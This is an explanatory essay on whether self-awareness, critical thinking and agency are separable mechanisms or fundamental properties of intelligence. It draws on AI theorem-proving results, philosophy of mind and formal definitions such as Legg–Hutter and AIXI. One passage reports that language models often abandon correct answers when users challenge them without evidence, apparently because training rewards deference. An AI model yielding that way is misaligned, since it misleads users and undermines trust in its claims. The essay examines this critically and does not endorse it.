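# Self-awareness, critical thinking and agency: separable mechanisms or fundamental properties of intelligence?

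## What the question asks, and the terms it needs

People commonly count self-awareness, critical thinking and agency (roughly, the capacity to act towards a goal) among the marks of intelligence. Philosophers, psychologists and AI researchers disagree about how closely these traits are tied to intelligence. Some hold that nothing could be highly intelligent without them, so anyone who builds a capable enough machine will also have built a self-aware and self-directed one. Others regard each trait as a bundle of mechanisms that engineers can build, measure and leave out one at a time. Whether developers can build a system that solves problems without pursuing any goal depends on whether agency can be separated from problem-solving.

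### A prover that misses its own errors

Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, to write mathematical proofs. A second model, the verifier, graded each proof 1 if it was complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it was sound but had small errors or omissions, and 0 if it had a fatal flaw. Training pushed the first model, the prover, towards higher grades. The prover could improve a faulty proof once the verifier had listed the faults. But when it wrote a proof and assessed it in a single response, it tended to rate the proof correct even where the verifier easily found flaws.

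Does this prover lack a component, or does it lack intelligence? The team treated the gap as a missing component and trained it in. The prover now had to append a self-assessment to every proof, and the reward became

R = 0.76 × P + 0.24 × S

where P is the verifier's grade for the proof and S is a score for the self-assessment. S is high only if the prover's own grade lies close to the verifier's and the faults it lists are real. So a worthless proof with a perfect self-grade earns 0, the same proof with an accurate account of its faults earns 0.24, and a perfect proof with a matching self-grade earns 1.

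After this training, the team ran 32 separate chains of attempts at each problem on the 2024 shortlist for the International Mathematical Olympiad. The proofs that the prover itself rated highest scored well above the average. The scores came from the team's own verifier, which is a weakness because the verifier had also provided the training signal. Human experts graded the competition results, including 118 out of 120 points on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate contest in which the best human score was 90. To get that result, the team searched over dozens of candidate proofs at a time.

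Someone who thinks the original prover lacked intelligence could reply that understanding a proof includes seeing which steps it most depends on and whether they hold. On this view, the prover had learned to write proofs it only half understood, and the extra training deepened its understanding. One would expect the following two findings if proving and checking drew on the same understanding. In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) gave four AI systems ten unpublished research problems and had expert referees grade the answers. The referees repeatedly found solutions that worked through the routine parts in detail but glossed over the hardest steps, sometimes with a bare appeal to "standard arguments". *QED* (2026) reports that a model often missed subtle flaws in its own proofs, even when it checked them in a separate call with no record of having written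 them.

Yet experts also miss their own errors, and nobody would conclude from this that they lack intelligence. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) reports that the company's researchers at first believed one of their model's proofs was probably correct, then changed their minds after outside analysis. According to unwire.hk's *GPT-6 Astra 做未公開物理題 50 題答對 49 題兼挑出人手答案錯處* (2026), a team of physicists tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 50 unpublished problems. When they gave it their own written solutions for comparison, it found subtle errors in them. A review then raised the model's score from nearly 90% to 49 out of 50.

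The symptom has also become less uniform. In February 2026 the organisers of First Proof, a project in which mathematicians pose unpublished research problems to AI systems, obtained confident proofs for all ten problems in their first batch, but only two were correct, as Scientific American's *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed* reported. For the October 2026 batch, First Proof (2026) introduced negative marks for wrong answers, to make withholding a doubtful proof the better policy. GPT-6 Astra submitted all ten proofs and got seven right. Siege, a package that Anthropic supplied around its model Claude Opus 5.5, withheld five and got three right, according to the scores in *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026). Siege was therefore wrong on two of the five proofs it submitted, a slightly worse rate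 than Astra's three in ten. The numbers are tiny, and the scores don't show whether the withheld proofs would have failed, but being able to decline to answer is still a different ability from knowing when to decline.

### What a language model is

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its core is a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic whose results depend on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. In the first stage of training, pre-training, developers give the network a vast body of text and have it assign a probability to every token that might come next. An automatic procedure then adjusts the weights so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. (Formally, it reduces −log p, where p is the probability the network gave to that token.) Chai and Railton (2025) point out in *Agency in Humans and AI* that nobody programs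 in rules; the network learns through generic algorithms and a great deal of data.

Pre-training produces a program that continues text. Developers then train it further on examples of good answers and by reinforcement learning, in which the model produces attempts, a person or a program scores them, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. DeepSeek trained its prover this way.

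After training, the weights usually stay fixed. The activations change from one token to the next. They are the numbers the network computes at each layer to make a prediction. Very loosely, the weights are like what a person has learned over the years, and the activations are like what they are thinking now. Researchers can record activations and look for patterns that accompany things like false statements. They can also add a chosen direction to the activations and watch how the output changes, which they call steering.

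The parts of such a network don't carry labels like "self-check", so researchers have to find out by experiment whether it contains one. A model on its own only turns text into more text. Memory between sessions, access to tools, loops and stopping rules come from a scaffold, which is ordinary software that runs the model repeatedly and acts on its output. Mathematicians who test these systems call it a harness.

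### Intelligence and self-awareness

Intelligence here means the ability to solve problems or reach goals across many kinds of task. Mathematicians have proposed more exact definitions, but this one has the advantage of leaving out self-awareness, critical thinking and agency. *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026) calls the monitoring and regulation of one's own thinking a "foundational component of intelligence". That may be true, but if the definition included it, the claim would be true by definition and no experiment could count against it.

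"Self-awareness" has the opposite trouble, of covering too much. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, used the phrase "suitcase words" in *The Emotion Machine* (2006) for names such as "consciousness" into which people pack several different processes. Unpacked, self-awareness contains at least these abilities:

- tracking one's body, as a robot arm does when it estimates where its joints are;
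- knowing what one knows, as a quiz contestant does who presses the buzzer only when the answer will come;
- recognising one's own output, as a teacher does who finds their own old handout in an unsigned pile;
- knowing one's situation, which for an AI system might include telling a test from real use.

A robot arm can track its joints without holding any information about what it knows, while a language model, which has no joints, may put sensible odds on its own answers. In *AI Awareness*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2025) divide self-awareness differently, into agency, body ownership, self-recognition, the sensing of inner bodily states, the boundaries of one's knowledge, and autobiographical memory. They treat knowledge of one's situation separately. Such differences between careful reviewers are a reason to test the abilities one by one. But Li and colleagues also argue that to count as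 self-aware, an individual has to fuse its bodily and cognitive information into one coherent identity. On their account, a machine that had every ability on the list but nothing connecting them would not be self-aware.

A self-model is information about a system's own body, abilities, states or likely behaviour that the system holds and uses. A manual stored on a phone describes the phone but is not a self-model, because the phone does not use it. A battery reading that makes the phone dim its screen is a very small self-model.

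### Metacognition, introspection and consciousness

Metacognition is monitoring and controlling one's own thinking. The distinction between monitoring and control goes back to a 1990 paper on memory by the psychologists Thomas Nelson and Louis Narens. They described an object level, where the learning or problem-solving happens, and a meta level, which contains a model of the object level. Monitoring carries information up to the meta level, as when a student senses that she hasn't understood a page, and control sends instructions back down, so that she rereads it. Either can fail while the other works. The student may notice that she hasn't understood the page but close the book anyway. The DeepSeek prover could repair a proof, but its own assessment seldom led it to start a repair.

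Liu and colleagues distinguish two measures of monitoring. Sensitivity is how well a person's confidence separates their right answers from their wrong ones, and calibration is how well it matches their actual rate of success. Someone who answers 100 questions, gets 70 right and states 70% confidence every time is perfectly calibrated but has no sensitivity, because their confidence is the same for right and wrong answers. Liu and colleagues also warn that the word has no settled meaning in work on language models, and that researchers often apply it to any procedure in which a model revises its output.

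Introspection is narrower than metacognition. It means reporting an internal state because of that state, not by inferring it from outside evidence. Suppose a model includes the words "I am not sure" in its answer to a chemistry question. It might do so because of activations that carry information about how reliable the answer is, or because it was trained on many human texts in which people hedge about chemistry. The statement could be accurate in both cases, but only the first would be introspection.

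Discussing a system's internal states raises the question of whether it has experiences. In 1995, the philosopher Ned Block helped separate this question from others by distinguishing two kinds of consciousness. A state is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like to be in it, such as tasting coffee. It is access conscious if its content is available for reasoning and for guiding speech and action. In Block's example, a person deep in conversation suddenly notices that a drill has been running outside for some time. Block suggests that the person had been experiencing the noise all along but only then gained access to it. He distinguished both kinds of consciousness from having a concept of oneself and from monitoring one's own states. The dispute about intelligence concerns access, self-models and monitoring, which involve what information a system has about itself and how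 it uses that information. One can therefore ask why the DeepSeek prover missed the gaps in its proofs without taking a view on whether it has experiences.

### Critical thinking and agency

Critical thinking is evaluating claims, evidence and one's own reasoning, and revising conclusions when the evaluation warrants it. The best-known attempt to define the term is a study reported by the philosopher Peter Facione in 1990. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer successive rounds of questions and see summaries of one another's replies until they approach agreement. The 46 panellists described critical thinking as purposeful, self-regulatory judgement and named six skills: interpretation, analysis, evaluation, inference, explanation and self-regulation. Self-regulation means applying the other skills to one's own reasoning. A thinker can be good at evaluation and poor at self-regulation.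 In mathematics, for example, finding an error in a physicist's solution calls for evaluation. Judging one's own proof, where the DeepSeek prover failed, also calls for self-regulation.

Agency is selecting actions for their expected effect on a goal and adjusting them as results come in. Chai and Railton break it into seven capacities: representing the environment and oneself, having goals, forming expectations about the value of possible actions, choosing among them, planning and self-monitoring, learning from unexpected results, and doing all this more or less without outside control. Each capacity comes in degrees, so they speak of an agent's profile of capacities. A sponge larva, for example, swims towards light, dodges threats and finds a place to settle, but cannot plan. In richer senses of the word, an agent also chooses its own final goals or answers morally for what it does. Chai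 and Railton note that people mostly set the final goals of present AI systems.

Chai and Railton nonetheless think agency belongs to the core of intelligence. Acting on an expectation tests it, so an agent learns from every failure as a passive system cannot. Their example is AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. Its developers found that it played better as they removed human input. Chai and Railton also grant that programs that predict protein structures are not usually considered agents. Those programs solve very hard problems without acting on anything. A defender of the link can answer that such programs do only one kind of task, while the definition of intelligence requires many.

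These definitions overlap. Li and colleagues list agency under self-awareness, Chai and Railton put self-monitoring inside agency, and the Delphi panel put self-regulation inside critical thinking. An experimenter who disables self-monitoring therefore disturbs all three traits, and has to report which ability changed because the trait names are too coarse to identify it.

### Three claims that are easy to run together

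The necessity claim is that no system can be highly intelligent without a given trait. The convergence claim is that training for competence tends to produce the trait even when nobody designs it in. The separability claim is that one can add, remove or vary the trait without much changing the system's other abilities.

The necessity, convergence and separability claims call for different evidence. One highly intelligent system without the trait would refute the necessity claim. The convergence claim is about a tendency, so supporting or undermining it takes many systems and training runs. Testing separability requires either an intervention or a dissociation, which is a case where damage or some other difference affects one capacity and spares another. In the DeepSeek work, Shao and colleagues observed that rewarding correct final answers did not by itself teach models to judge proofs, which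 counts against convergence under that kind of training. They could then add self-assessment, as the separability claim predicts, but the prover used its assessments to improve its proofs, so the rest of its ability did not stay the same. The work provides little evidence about necessity unless one considers the original prover highly intelligent.

Much confusion comes from decomposition, the practice of explaining a capacity by simpler capacities and how they are organised. A heart consists of chambers, valves, muscle and a patch of cells that sets the rhythm. Physiologists can measure each of these parts and surgeons can replace a valve, but the body still needs a heart. Likewise, showing that self-awareness consists of mechanisms does not show that intelligence can do without it. A trait can also arise reliably without being needed. Nearly every human body grows an appendix, and people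 live normally after a surgeon removes it. Reading, by contrast, is necessary for practising law but does not arise on its own, since children who get better at talking do not start to read until someone teaches them.

The claims are connected in one way. If someone removes a trait from a highly intelligent system and its other abilities survive, the necessity claim is false for that trait. Varying a trait without removing it does not show that the trait is unnecessary, just as replacing a heart valve does not show that the patient can live without a heart.

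A claim that self-criticism is necessary could be true of a system as a whole but false of any one model inside it. During open-heart surgery, the patient still needs blood pumped, but a machine does it instead of the heart. Developers can similarly move self-criticism out of a model. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* describes how companies and academic teams use additional language models to check a base model's work and push it to continue. In First Proof's October batch, the academic harness ProofCouncil, which combines GPT-6 Astra with several other models, solved nine problems, while Astra alone solved seven. ProofCouncil also cost $1,888, compared with $36 for Astra alone, so extra computation may explain as much of the gain as criticism does.

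The checker need not be a language model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that when OpenAI released results on 372 open mathematical problems in October 2026, 42% came with a complete certificate from Lean, a program that verifies each step of a formal proof. When it was written, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements Lean checked matched the original problems. Lean cannot make that comparison, so someone or something else has to.

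## Philosophical arguments for and against breaking the traits into parts

In 1950, when few electronic computers existed, the mathematician Alan Turing reviewed objections to the idea that machines could think. Many were claims that no machine would ever do a particular thing, such as enjoy strawberries and cream or "be the subject of its own thought". Turing (1950) suspected that people were generalising from the machines they had seen, which were ugly and useful for only one purpose each.

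Turing wrote that, strictly, one could answer the objection that a machine cannot think about itself only after showing that it had thoughts about something. But people who worked with computers already spoke of the subject matter of a machine's operations. When a machine is solving x² − 40x − 11 = 0, that equation is its subject matter. By the same standard, a machine is its own subject matter when it helps to write its own programs or predicts the effect of a change to its structure. It could also observe the results of its behaviour and modify its programs to achieve some purpose better. Turing expected these abilities in the near future.

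Turing's reply replaces "thought" with "operations", and a critic can reject that substitution. Turing quotes the surgeon Geoffrey Jefferson, who demanded a machine that could not only write a sonnet "but know that it had written it". A program that prints a sonnet and records this in its log file has itself as subject matter in a small way, but that would not have satisfied Jefferson. Turing thought such complaints were often the argument from consciousness in disguise. He also noticed that explaining how a machine could do the thing in question seldom impresses anyone, because people find any mechanical method "really rather base".

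The impression that the parts are too crude to produce self-awareness is a poor guide to whether they can. An explanation of self-awareness has to end in things that are not self-aware, or it would explain nothing, so its parts will always look crude next to the whole. A critic has to identify what the parts would still fail to do when properly organised.

### How a capacity comes apart

In "Functional Analysis" (1975), the philosopher Robert Cummins explained what a system can do largely by how its parts are organised. An assembly line can make a product that none of its workers could make alone, because each can do one task and the line puts the tasks in order. Cummins thought an analysis explains more if the parts are much simpler than the whole and different from it in kind, so that much of the explanation has to come from how they are organised.

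By that standard, DeepSeek's pairing of a prover with a verifier separates writing proofs from judging them but explains little about either ability. Engineers can retrain, measure or replace the verifier, but it is a large language model about as sophisticated as the prover, so the pairing doesn't explain how anything judges a proof.

In *Brainstorms* (1978), the philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that explaining a mental ability through inner agents need not lead to an endless regress. The regress threatens when, for example, someone explains vision by saying that an inner viewer looks at a picture in the brain, because they then have to explain how the viewer sees. Dennett answered that inner agents do no harm as long as each is less clever than the one it helps to explain. A clever agent can be replaced by a committee of simpler ones, and each of those by a committee of still simpler ones,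 until the remaining agents only have to answer yes or no, which a switch can do. This shows that the regress can stop, but somebody still has to produce such an analysis to show that a particular trait has one.

From the 1990s on, Aaron Sloman, a philosopher who worked in AI, and his colleagues tried to sketch an architecture for whole minds. Its reactive layer responds directly to conditions, as when a hand pulls back from a hot pan. Its deliberative layer represents possible actions and compares them before any is taken. A third layer, which Sloman's student Luc Beaudoin named meta-management, monitors, evaluates and to some extent redirects the other two. Someone stuck on a crossword clue uses this third layer when she notices that she keeps trying the same wrong word and moves to another clue.

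Sloman and his colleagues applied the scheme to grief. A bereaved person's thoughts return to the death even after she has decided to work, and on their account she can notice where her attention is going but cannot keep it on her work. Animals and machines might have different combinations of these mechanisms, in which case it would be more useful to ask what a creature can monitor in itself and what it can change than whether it is self-aware. But a layer can't always be removed without affecting the others, because meta-management needs other processes to manage and may use the deliberative layer's machinery to manage them.

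### Doubting a conclusion, step by step

In *Toward Criteria for Artificial Self-Consciousness*, Rousse (2026) describes someone who sees a food truck closing its window and concludes that the truck is closed. If the window reopens, they should be ready to withdraw that judgement.

A program can do something similar. It stores the entry "truck closed" with a pointer to the entry that supports it, "window shut". When its camera detects an open window, the program compares the new entry with the old one. If they differ, it uses the pointers to find every conclusion that depended on the old entry and marks each as unsupported. Jon Doyle described a general program of this sort, a truth maintenance system, in 1979.

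Doubt usually comes in degrees, which the program can handle with odds. Suppose that it had put the odds that the truck was closed at 9 to 1, and that an open window is 20 times as likely if the truck is open as if it is closed. Bayes' rule for updating on evidence says to multiply:

(9 : 1) × (1 : 20) = 9 : 20

The probability that the truck is closed falls from 90% to 9/29, or about 31%. If the program's rule is to look again below 80% and withdraw the conclusion below 50%, the program now withdraws the conclusion.

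None of these steps requires any understanding of trucks. To follow a pointer, the machine reads a number from one place in memory and goes to the place with that number. It compares two entries bit by bit, using a circuit that outputs 1 if two bits differ and 0 if they match. Four NAND gates are enough to build that circuit, and a NAND gate outputs 0 only when both of its inputs are 1. Similar gates can multiply by shifting and adding bits, and all of these gates are examples of Dennett's dimmest agents.

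However, a programmer supplied the factor of 20 and decided that windows mattered and the colour of the awning didn't. The program suffers no consequences if it is wrong about the truck, and it would be strange to blame it for the mistake. Opponents of decomposition start from gaps like these. Their arguments might establish that a trait has no parts, that no computer could run the parts, or only that existing systems lack some of them. Only in the last case could engineers try to build what is missing.

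### A stake in the world

In *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the philosopher and computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith distinguished judgement from "reckoning". A reckoning system manipulates representations without being committed to whether they represent the world correctly. In *Reckoning and Judgment*, the summary of a talk on the same theme, he describes judgement as deliberative thought that is "grounded in ethical commitment and responsible action" and appropriate to the situation.

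A navigation program may plan a route over a bridge that collapsed last night because the bridge is still on its map. The route is correct according to the map. The driver stops at the edge because she treats the map as being about the road, and when the two disagree, she concludes that the map is wrong. An engineer can add a camera and a rule that the camera overrides the map. Someone with Smith's view could answer that the program now has two representations and a rule for preferring one, but it still doesn't judge either one by whether it matches the actual road, and it has nothing at stake if the car goes into the river.

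The book lists several requirements for holding a representation accountable to the world, beyond reliably revising it in response to evidence and looking for more evidence when a mistake would have serious consequences. The system must be directed at reality, distinguish objects from representations of them, and distinguish the actual from the possible and the impossible. It must also sense that something is at stake, and care. Some of these requirements look like engineering tasks. For example, a chess program that examines a move before playing it already distinguishes possible positions from the actual one, in a limited way. The list is therefore a partial decomposition of judgement, and caring is the hardest item to decompose.

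A defender of decomposition would break caring down too, into behaviors such as checking more carefully when errors would be serious, refusing to approve a doubtful result, and giving up a claim one would like to keep. The natural reply is that people do these things because they have lives in which things matter, and that a machine trained to do them copies the effect without the cause. Even if this is true, the missing cause would not affect which problems the machine could solve, as long as it behaved the same way in new and difficult situations.

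The argument does not establish that judgement has no parts or that no computer could exercise it. Smith restricts the claim to AI "as currently conceived". According to Philosophy Now's review, *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence by Brian Cantwell Smith*, the barrier is the way algorithms engage with the world, not a shortage of computing power. Faster chips would therefore not help, but a different kind of system might. Smith also expects reckoning systems to change the world, which implies that great problem-solving power can exist without judgement. This is close to what defenders of separability say. Smith denies that such systems are genuinely intelligent because he counts judgement as part of intelligence, which the definition used in this report does not.

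### Relevance, life and agency

In a 1984 essay, Dennett imagined a robot that has to rescue its spare battery from a room where the battery and a time bomb sit on the same wagon. The first robot pulls the wagon out with the bomb still on it. Its designers build a second robot that works out the consequences of its actions, but the bomb goes off just after it has finished proving that removing the wagon won't change the colour of the walls. A third robot can tell relevant consequences from irrelevant ones, but it sits outside the room ignoring thousands of consequences it has found to be irrelevant until the bomb explodes.

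In *Naturalizing relevance realization*, Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024) argue from the difficulty of determining what is relevant that agency and cognition are not computational. Any situation has indefinitely many features, and the relevant ones have no property in common. Which features matter also depends on the animal. A paramecium has to drill through water as if it were syrup, while a porpoise glides through it. Before anyone can apply rules to a problem, they have to decide which features the rules will cover. If they use another calculation to decide that, they first have to decide which features that calculation will cover, and so on without end.

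Jaeger and colleagues argue that organisms escape the regress because they have goals of their own. A living cell makes the enzymes and membrane that keep it going and dies if it stops making them, so some things are good or bad for it regardless of what anyone else wants. A program gets its goals from outside and works in a setting that someone has defined in advance. They conclude that only living beings can work out what is relevant, and that the hope of building a purely algorithmic system that thinks and acts like a person is unrealistic.

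The regress is a problem for a system that has to calculate what matters before each calculation, but not for one that starts out sensitive to some things and blind to others. Jaeger and colleagues describe such a system, a bacterium that swims up a sugar gradient through an evolved automatic response. They count this as dealing with relevance, although the bacterium has no awareness of what it is doing and very little flexibility. This raises the question of why training can't provide the starting point if natural selection can. They answer that a program able to choose between several frames only has a larger frame, and that training always aims at a target somebody else has set. Their argument then depends mainly on where goals come from, rather than on calculation.

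Turing had considered a similar argument, which held that people are not machines because no rulebook could tell a person what to do in every circumstance, such as when a traffic light shows red and green together. He agreed that no such rulebook was possible but rejected the conclusion, because laws of nature might still govern a person's behaviour even without a complete set of rules that the person could consciously follow. Similarly, some mechanism might handle relevance well enough even without a complete theory of relevance. Jaeger and colleagues grant that programs can imitate parts of the process and deny only that they could capture all of it. They do not estimate how much a program would miss, which someone would need to know to predict what it could do.

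They draw further support from the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen, who claimed that no algorithm could completely model an organism. Rosen called an organism closed to efficient causation, which means that everything in it that does the making is itself made by something in it. A simplified version has three equations:

f(a) = b  g(b) = f  b(f) = g

Here f is the metabolism, which turns food a into products b. The repair process g uses b to make f again, and b acts on f to make g. Only the food comes from outside. The equations look viciously circular because f, g and b each need one of the others to exist first.

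Several critics maintain that they can nonetheless be written down and computed. Mossio, Longo and Stewart (2009), in *A computable expression of closure to efficient causation*, expressed the idea in the lambda calculus, a standard formal language for computation in which functions can take other functions as inputs, and found no obstacle in principle to simulating it. Gatherer and Galpin (2013), in *Rosen's (M,R) system in process algebra*, built Rosen's system in a formal language for processes that run side by side. Enactivists, who hold that cognition grows out of an organism's own activity in the world, have sometimes relied on Rosen, but his argument has also met resistance among them. Korbak (2023), in *Self-organisation, (M, R)–systems and enactive cognitive science*, objects that the argument treats living systems as unchanging over time and independent of their material, which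 enactivists cannot accept.

Jaeger and colleagues concede to Mossio and colleagues that computability is not the real issue. They reply that a simulation repeats symbolic steps, whereas a cell's parts physically build one another and must all be present before any of them can start. This fairly describes how a cell differs from a program. It would keep ordinary software from being an agent in their sense, which requires acting by norms that come from keeping oneself alive. But software could still be an agent in the sense used in this report, which has no such requirement.

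Their own theory divides agency into many parts, so they don't show that it has none. They divide the self-production of a cell into making large molecules, maintaining the cell's interior and controlling what crosses its membrane. They say each of these can be described separately, but none can exist without the others. We can therefore explain the capacity by dividing it into parts, but an engineer could not remove one part and keep the rest. They also admit that nobody has fully worked out how the norm of staying alive connects with other norms. A mathematician who skips dinner to finish a proof is following a norm that doesn't obviously come from her metabolism, so it is hard to argue that a system without a metabolism could not follow it.

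Luciano Floridi, a philosopher of information, thinks machines have agency but not intelligence. In "AI as Agency Without Intelligence" (2023), he argued that engineers have separated the ability to act successfully from any need to understand what one is doing. He often uses the dishwasher as an example. Engineers put a simple machine inside a box where hot water and fixed racks make intelligence unnecessary, rather than building a humanoid robot to stand at the sink. Floridi thinks people are adapting much of the world to AI in the same way.

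Floridi's disagreement with Jaeger and colleagues is partly about what "agent" means. In earlier work with Jeff Sanders, he counted something as an agent if it interacts with its environment, can change its state without an outside prompt, and can adapt the rules by which it does so. These criteria don't require a body that maintains itself. His definition of intelligence also includes understanding, so a system that solved problems of every kind without understanding them would be unintelligent by his definition but highly intelligent by the one used here.

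Floridi's argument also depends on a factual question, which is how much of a machine's success comes from surroundings that people have prepared for it. A dishwasher, for example, works only inside the box built for it. The better a system copes in unprepared surroundings, the less of its success Floridi can attribute to such preparation. Even if he is right about current systems, he has shown only that a system can act successfully without understanding. That is no evidence that a system could understand a great deal and never act, and Chai and Railton, who put agency at the core of intelligence, would doubt that it could.

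### One standpoint that answers for its claims

Rousse objects to treating self-awareness as accurate self-observation. Someone who is asked whether she believes the food truck is closed looks at the truck and decides, rather than searching her mind for a belief. A person who discovers an implicit bias by watching his own behaviour may be right about it, but he knows it as a fact about himself and rejects it as a view. A machine that reported its internal states perfectly, which is the ability that experiments on introspection look for, might likewise know all its "beliefs" as facts about itself without endorsing any of them.

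On this account, the witness lacks a standpoint from which to commit to a claim and take responsibility for it. A cat that runs to the sound of a tin opener expects food, but it can't ask whether the sound is good evidence. To ask that, a subject has to bring different pieces of evidence together and judge what they jointly support. Rousse takes this from Immanuel Kant, who wrote that the "I think" must be able to accompany all my representations. If one module registers a shut window and another registers an "open" sign, that alone doesn't mean anyone is weighing the two against each other.

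Yet Rousse also lists parts that designers could aim for. A system would have to keep its earlier statements as positions it had taken, and detect conflicts among them and with new evidence. It would need a motive to get things right for their own sake, since otherwise it might settle a conflict in whichever way was convenient. And it would have to revise its standing commitments during use when something showed it was wrong. The truck program does most of this on a small scale, but it lacks the motive. Rousse mentions truth maintenance as a step in this direction but does not think that it or any other current approach is enough.

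Rousse thinks present language models clearly fall short. Their weights stay fixed, so they don't carry what they learn in one conversation into the next. They often give up a correct answer when a user challenges it without evidence. When a model admits a mistake, he thinks it is giving a suitable reply rather than withdrawing a commitment.

These are failings of particular systems. A scaffold can store a model's claims between conversations, although storing a claim is not the same as standing by it. Rousse attributes some of the yielding to training that rewards deference, and developers can change what they reward. The harder part of his argument is that when a person withdraws a claim because it was shown to be false, the "because" means more than one state causing another.

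One can test some of what this might mean. If a user insists that the truck is closed while the camera shows an open window, the system's answer would show whether it is responding to the user's approval or to the state of the truck. Repeating this with different pressures and different evidence would show what its revisions depend on. If a machine passed all such tests, resisted bad challenges and gave good reasons when asked, anything still missing would have no effect on which problems it could solve. It might matter a great deal for whether anyone should blame the machine, which is one of Rousse's concerns, but that is a different question from whether the machine is intelligent.

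In *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI*, Fleig-Goldstein (2026) holds that a system is committed to a norm if and only if it can keep performing well towards the relevant goal, with the best use of its resources, by making appropriate changes to itself. He thinks experiments can detect this capacity. A system that has it could then be answerable without anything more. Rousse wavers on this point. He sums up answerability as "giving a damn" about what is so, but later mentions other philosophers' speculation that a system without experience might have the competence to follow norms. He adds that such a system could not give a damn. If so, either a system can have this competence without caring, or the system was never answerable in his sense.

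The demand for a single standpoint raises a more practical difficulty. Rousse points out that developers retrain models, roll them back and run many copies at once, so it is often unclear who would answer for an earlier claim. The same problem arises within a single ProofCouncil task. If a proof turned out to be wrong, it would be unclear which of the models that worked on it should withdraw it. An engineer could add a shared record of claims and a procedure for correcting them. Companies correct their accounts in much this way, with ledgers and auditors, though no one person has seen all the evidence. But companies also have people who sign the accounts and can lose their jobs if the accounts are wrong.

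## What mathematical theories of intelligence require

Arguments about judgement and answerability often depend on what each writer counts as intelligence. A mathematical definition fixes this in advance, so anyone can check whether it assumes self-awareness or agency, implies them, or does neither.

### Intelligence as a weighted score

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, condensed many informal definitions by psychologists and AI researchers into one: an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They then turned it into a formula:

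Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E

Here π is the agent, a rule that takes the whole history of interaction and gives a probability for each possible next action. An environment μ is a similar rule that takes the history, including the agent's latest action, and gives a probability for each possible observation and reward. The reward is a number that measures how good the agent's situation is. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in that environment. Legg and Hutter define E as the set of environments whose probabilities a computer could calculate and in which the total reward can't exceed 1.

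K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop can print it, while a long run of coin flips almost never has a description much shorter than itself. The weight 2^(−K(μ)) halves with every extra bit, so an environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of about a thousandth, and one that takes 20 bits about a millionth. Υ, the agent's universal intelligence, is the sum of all its weighted results.

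An agent therefore scores well by coping with many simple environments. The chess computer Deep Blue has a very high V in chess, but chess takes many bits to describe and Deep Blue can do nothing else. Legg and Hutter rank it below a basic program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward.

They justify the weights by Occam's razor, which prefers the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. The sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 continues with 10 if the rule is 2k, but a longer polynomial fits the same four numbers and continues with 58. Intelligence tests count 10 as correct. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports linking intelligence to good decisions in many environments but rejects this appeal to Occam's razor.

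The weights also depend on the programming language used to measure K. Legg and Hutter expected this to matter little for highly intelligent machines, as long as the language was simple. Jan Leike and Hutter showed in 2015 that any computable agent can be given a score close to the maximum by choosing a suitable language. The measure therefore cannot be used to rank machines until someone has defended a choice of language, but one can still see which traits it assumes.

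### What the formula takes for granted

Legg and Hutter's definition assumes agency, because π is by definition an agent and V measures its success at getting reward. They grant that something might be intelligent without having any objective, but set this case aside because such intelligence would be unobservable and have no practical consequence. However, their requirement for being an agent is very weak. A program that acts at random is an agent with a low score, and so is a rock, if lying still counts as an action.

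No part of the formula refers to what happens inside π. Legg and Hutter discuss Ned Block's imaginary machine that passes for intelligent by looking up every answer in a gigantic table. They accept that a table with the right entries would score as highly as any other agent that behaved the same way. The machine would have no self-model, and it would look up its actions rather than select them for their expected effects. The example shows that the definition doesn't require these traits. Nobody could build a table that large, though, so a real machine might still need them.

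Critics complained that the formula leaves out consciousness, creativity, emotion and free will. Legg and Hutter replied that such properties matter for their purpose only if they make a measurable difference to performance in some well-defined environment, in which case Υ already reflects that difference. A property that makes no such difference may still exist, but they considered it irrelevant to building powerful and flexible machines.

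The same reply applies to self-knowledge. An environment could ask quiz questions and require the agent to state its confidence c in each answer. The reward would be 1 − (c − x)², where x is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. (One would have to scale the rewards down to keep the total below 1.) An agent that is right 60% of the time averages 0.76 per question if it states 60%, but 0.67 if it states 90%. So the agent scores higher if it knows how reliable it is. But an ideal reasoner would not need a separate mechanism to monitor its answers, because it could report the probability it had already assigned to each answer.

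### AIXI and the world it stands outside

Hutter had already described the agent with the highest possible score, which he named AIXI. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, give its rule for choosing an action at step k, where m is the last step:

aₖ = arg max(aₖ) Σ(oₖrₖ) … max(aₘ) Σ(oₘrₘ) [rₖ + … + rₘ] × Σ(q) 2^(−ℓ(q))

The brackets after each "max" and Σ show what it ranges over. The q at the right-hand end ranges over all the programs that would produce a given series of observations o and rewards r in response to the agent's actions a. Each extra bit of a program's length ℓ(q) halves its weight, and the sum excludes programs that contradict the history so far. The square brackets contain the total reward from now until the end. The alternating sums and maxima mean that AIXI averages over everything the environment might do next, assumes that it will choose the best action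 after seeing what happened, and repeats this for every later step. It resembles a chess player who follows every line to the end of the game, for every game whose rules fit what she has seen.

No program can carry out this calculation exactly. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) describes AIXI as more a formal definition than an algorithm, because it is only limit-computable. This means a program could produce guesses that eventually settled on AIXI's action, but nobody could tell when they had settled. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) caution in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* that AIXI may be even harder to compute without approximation.

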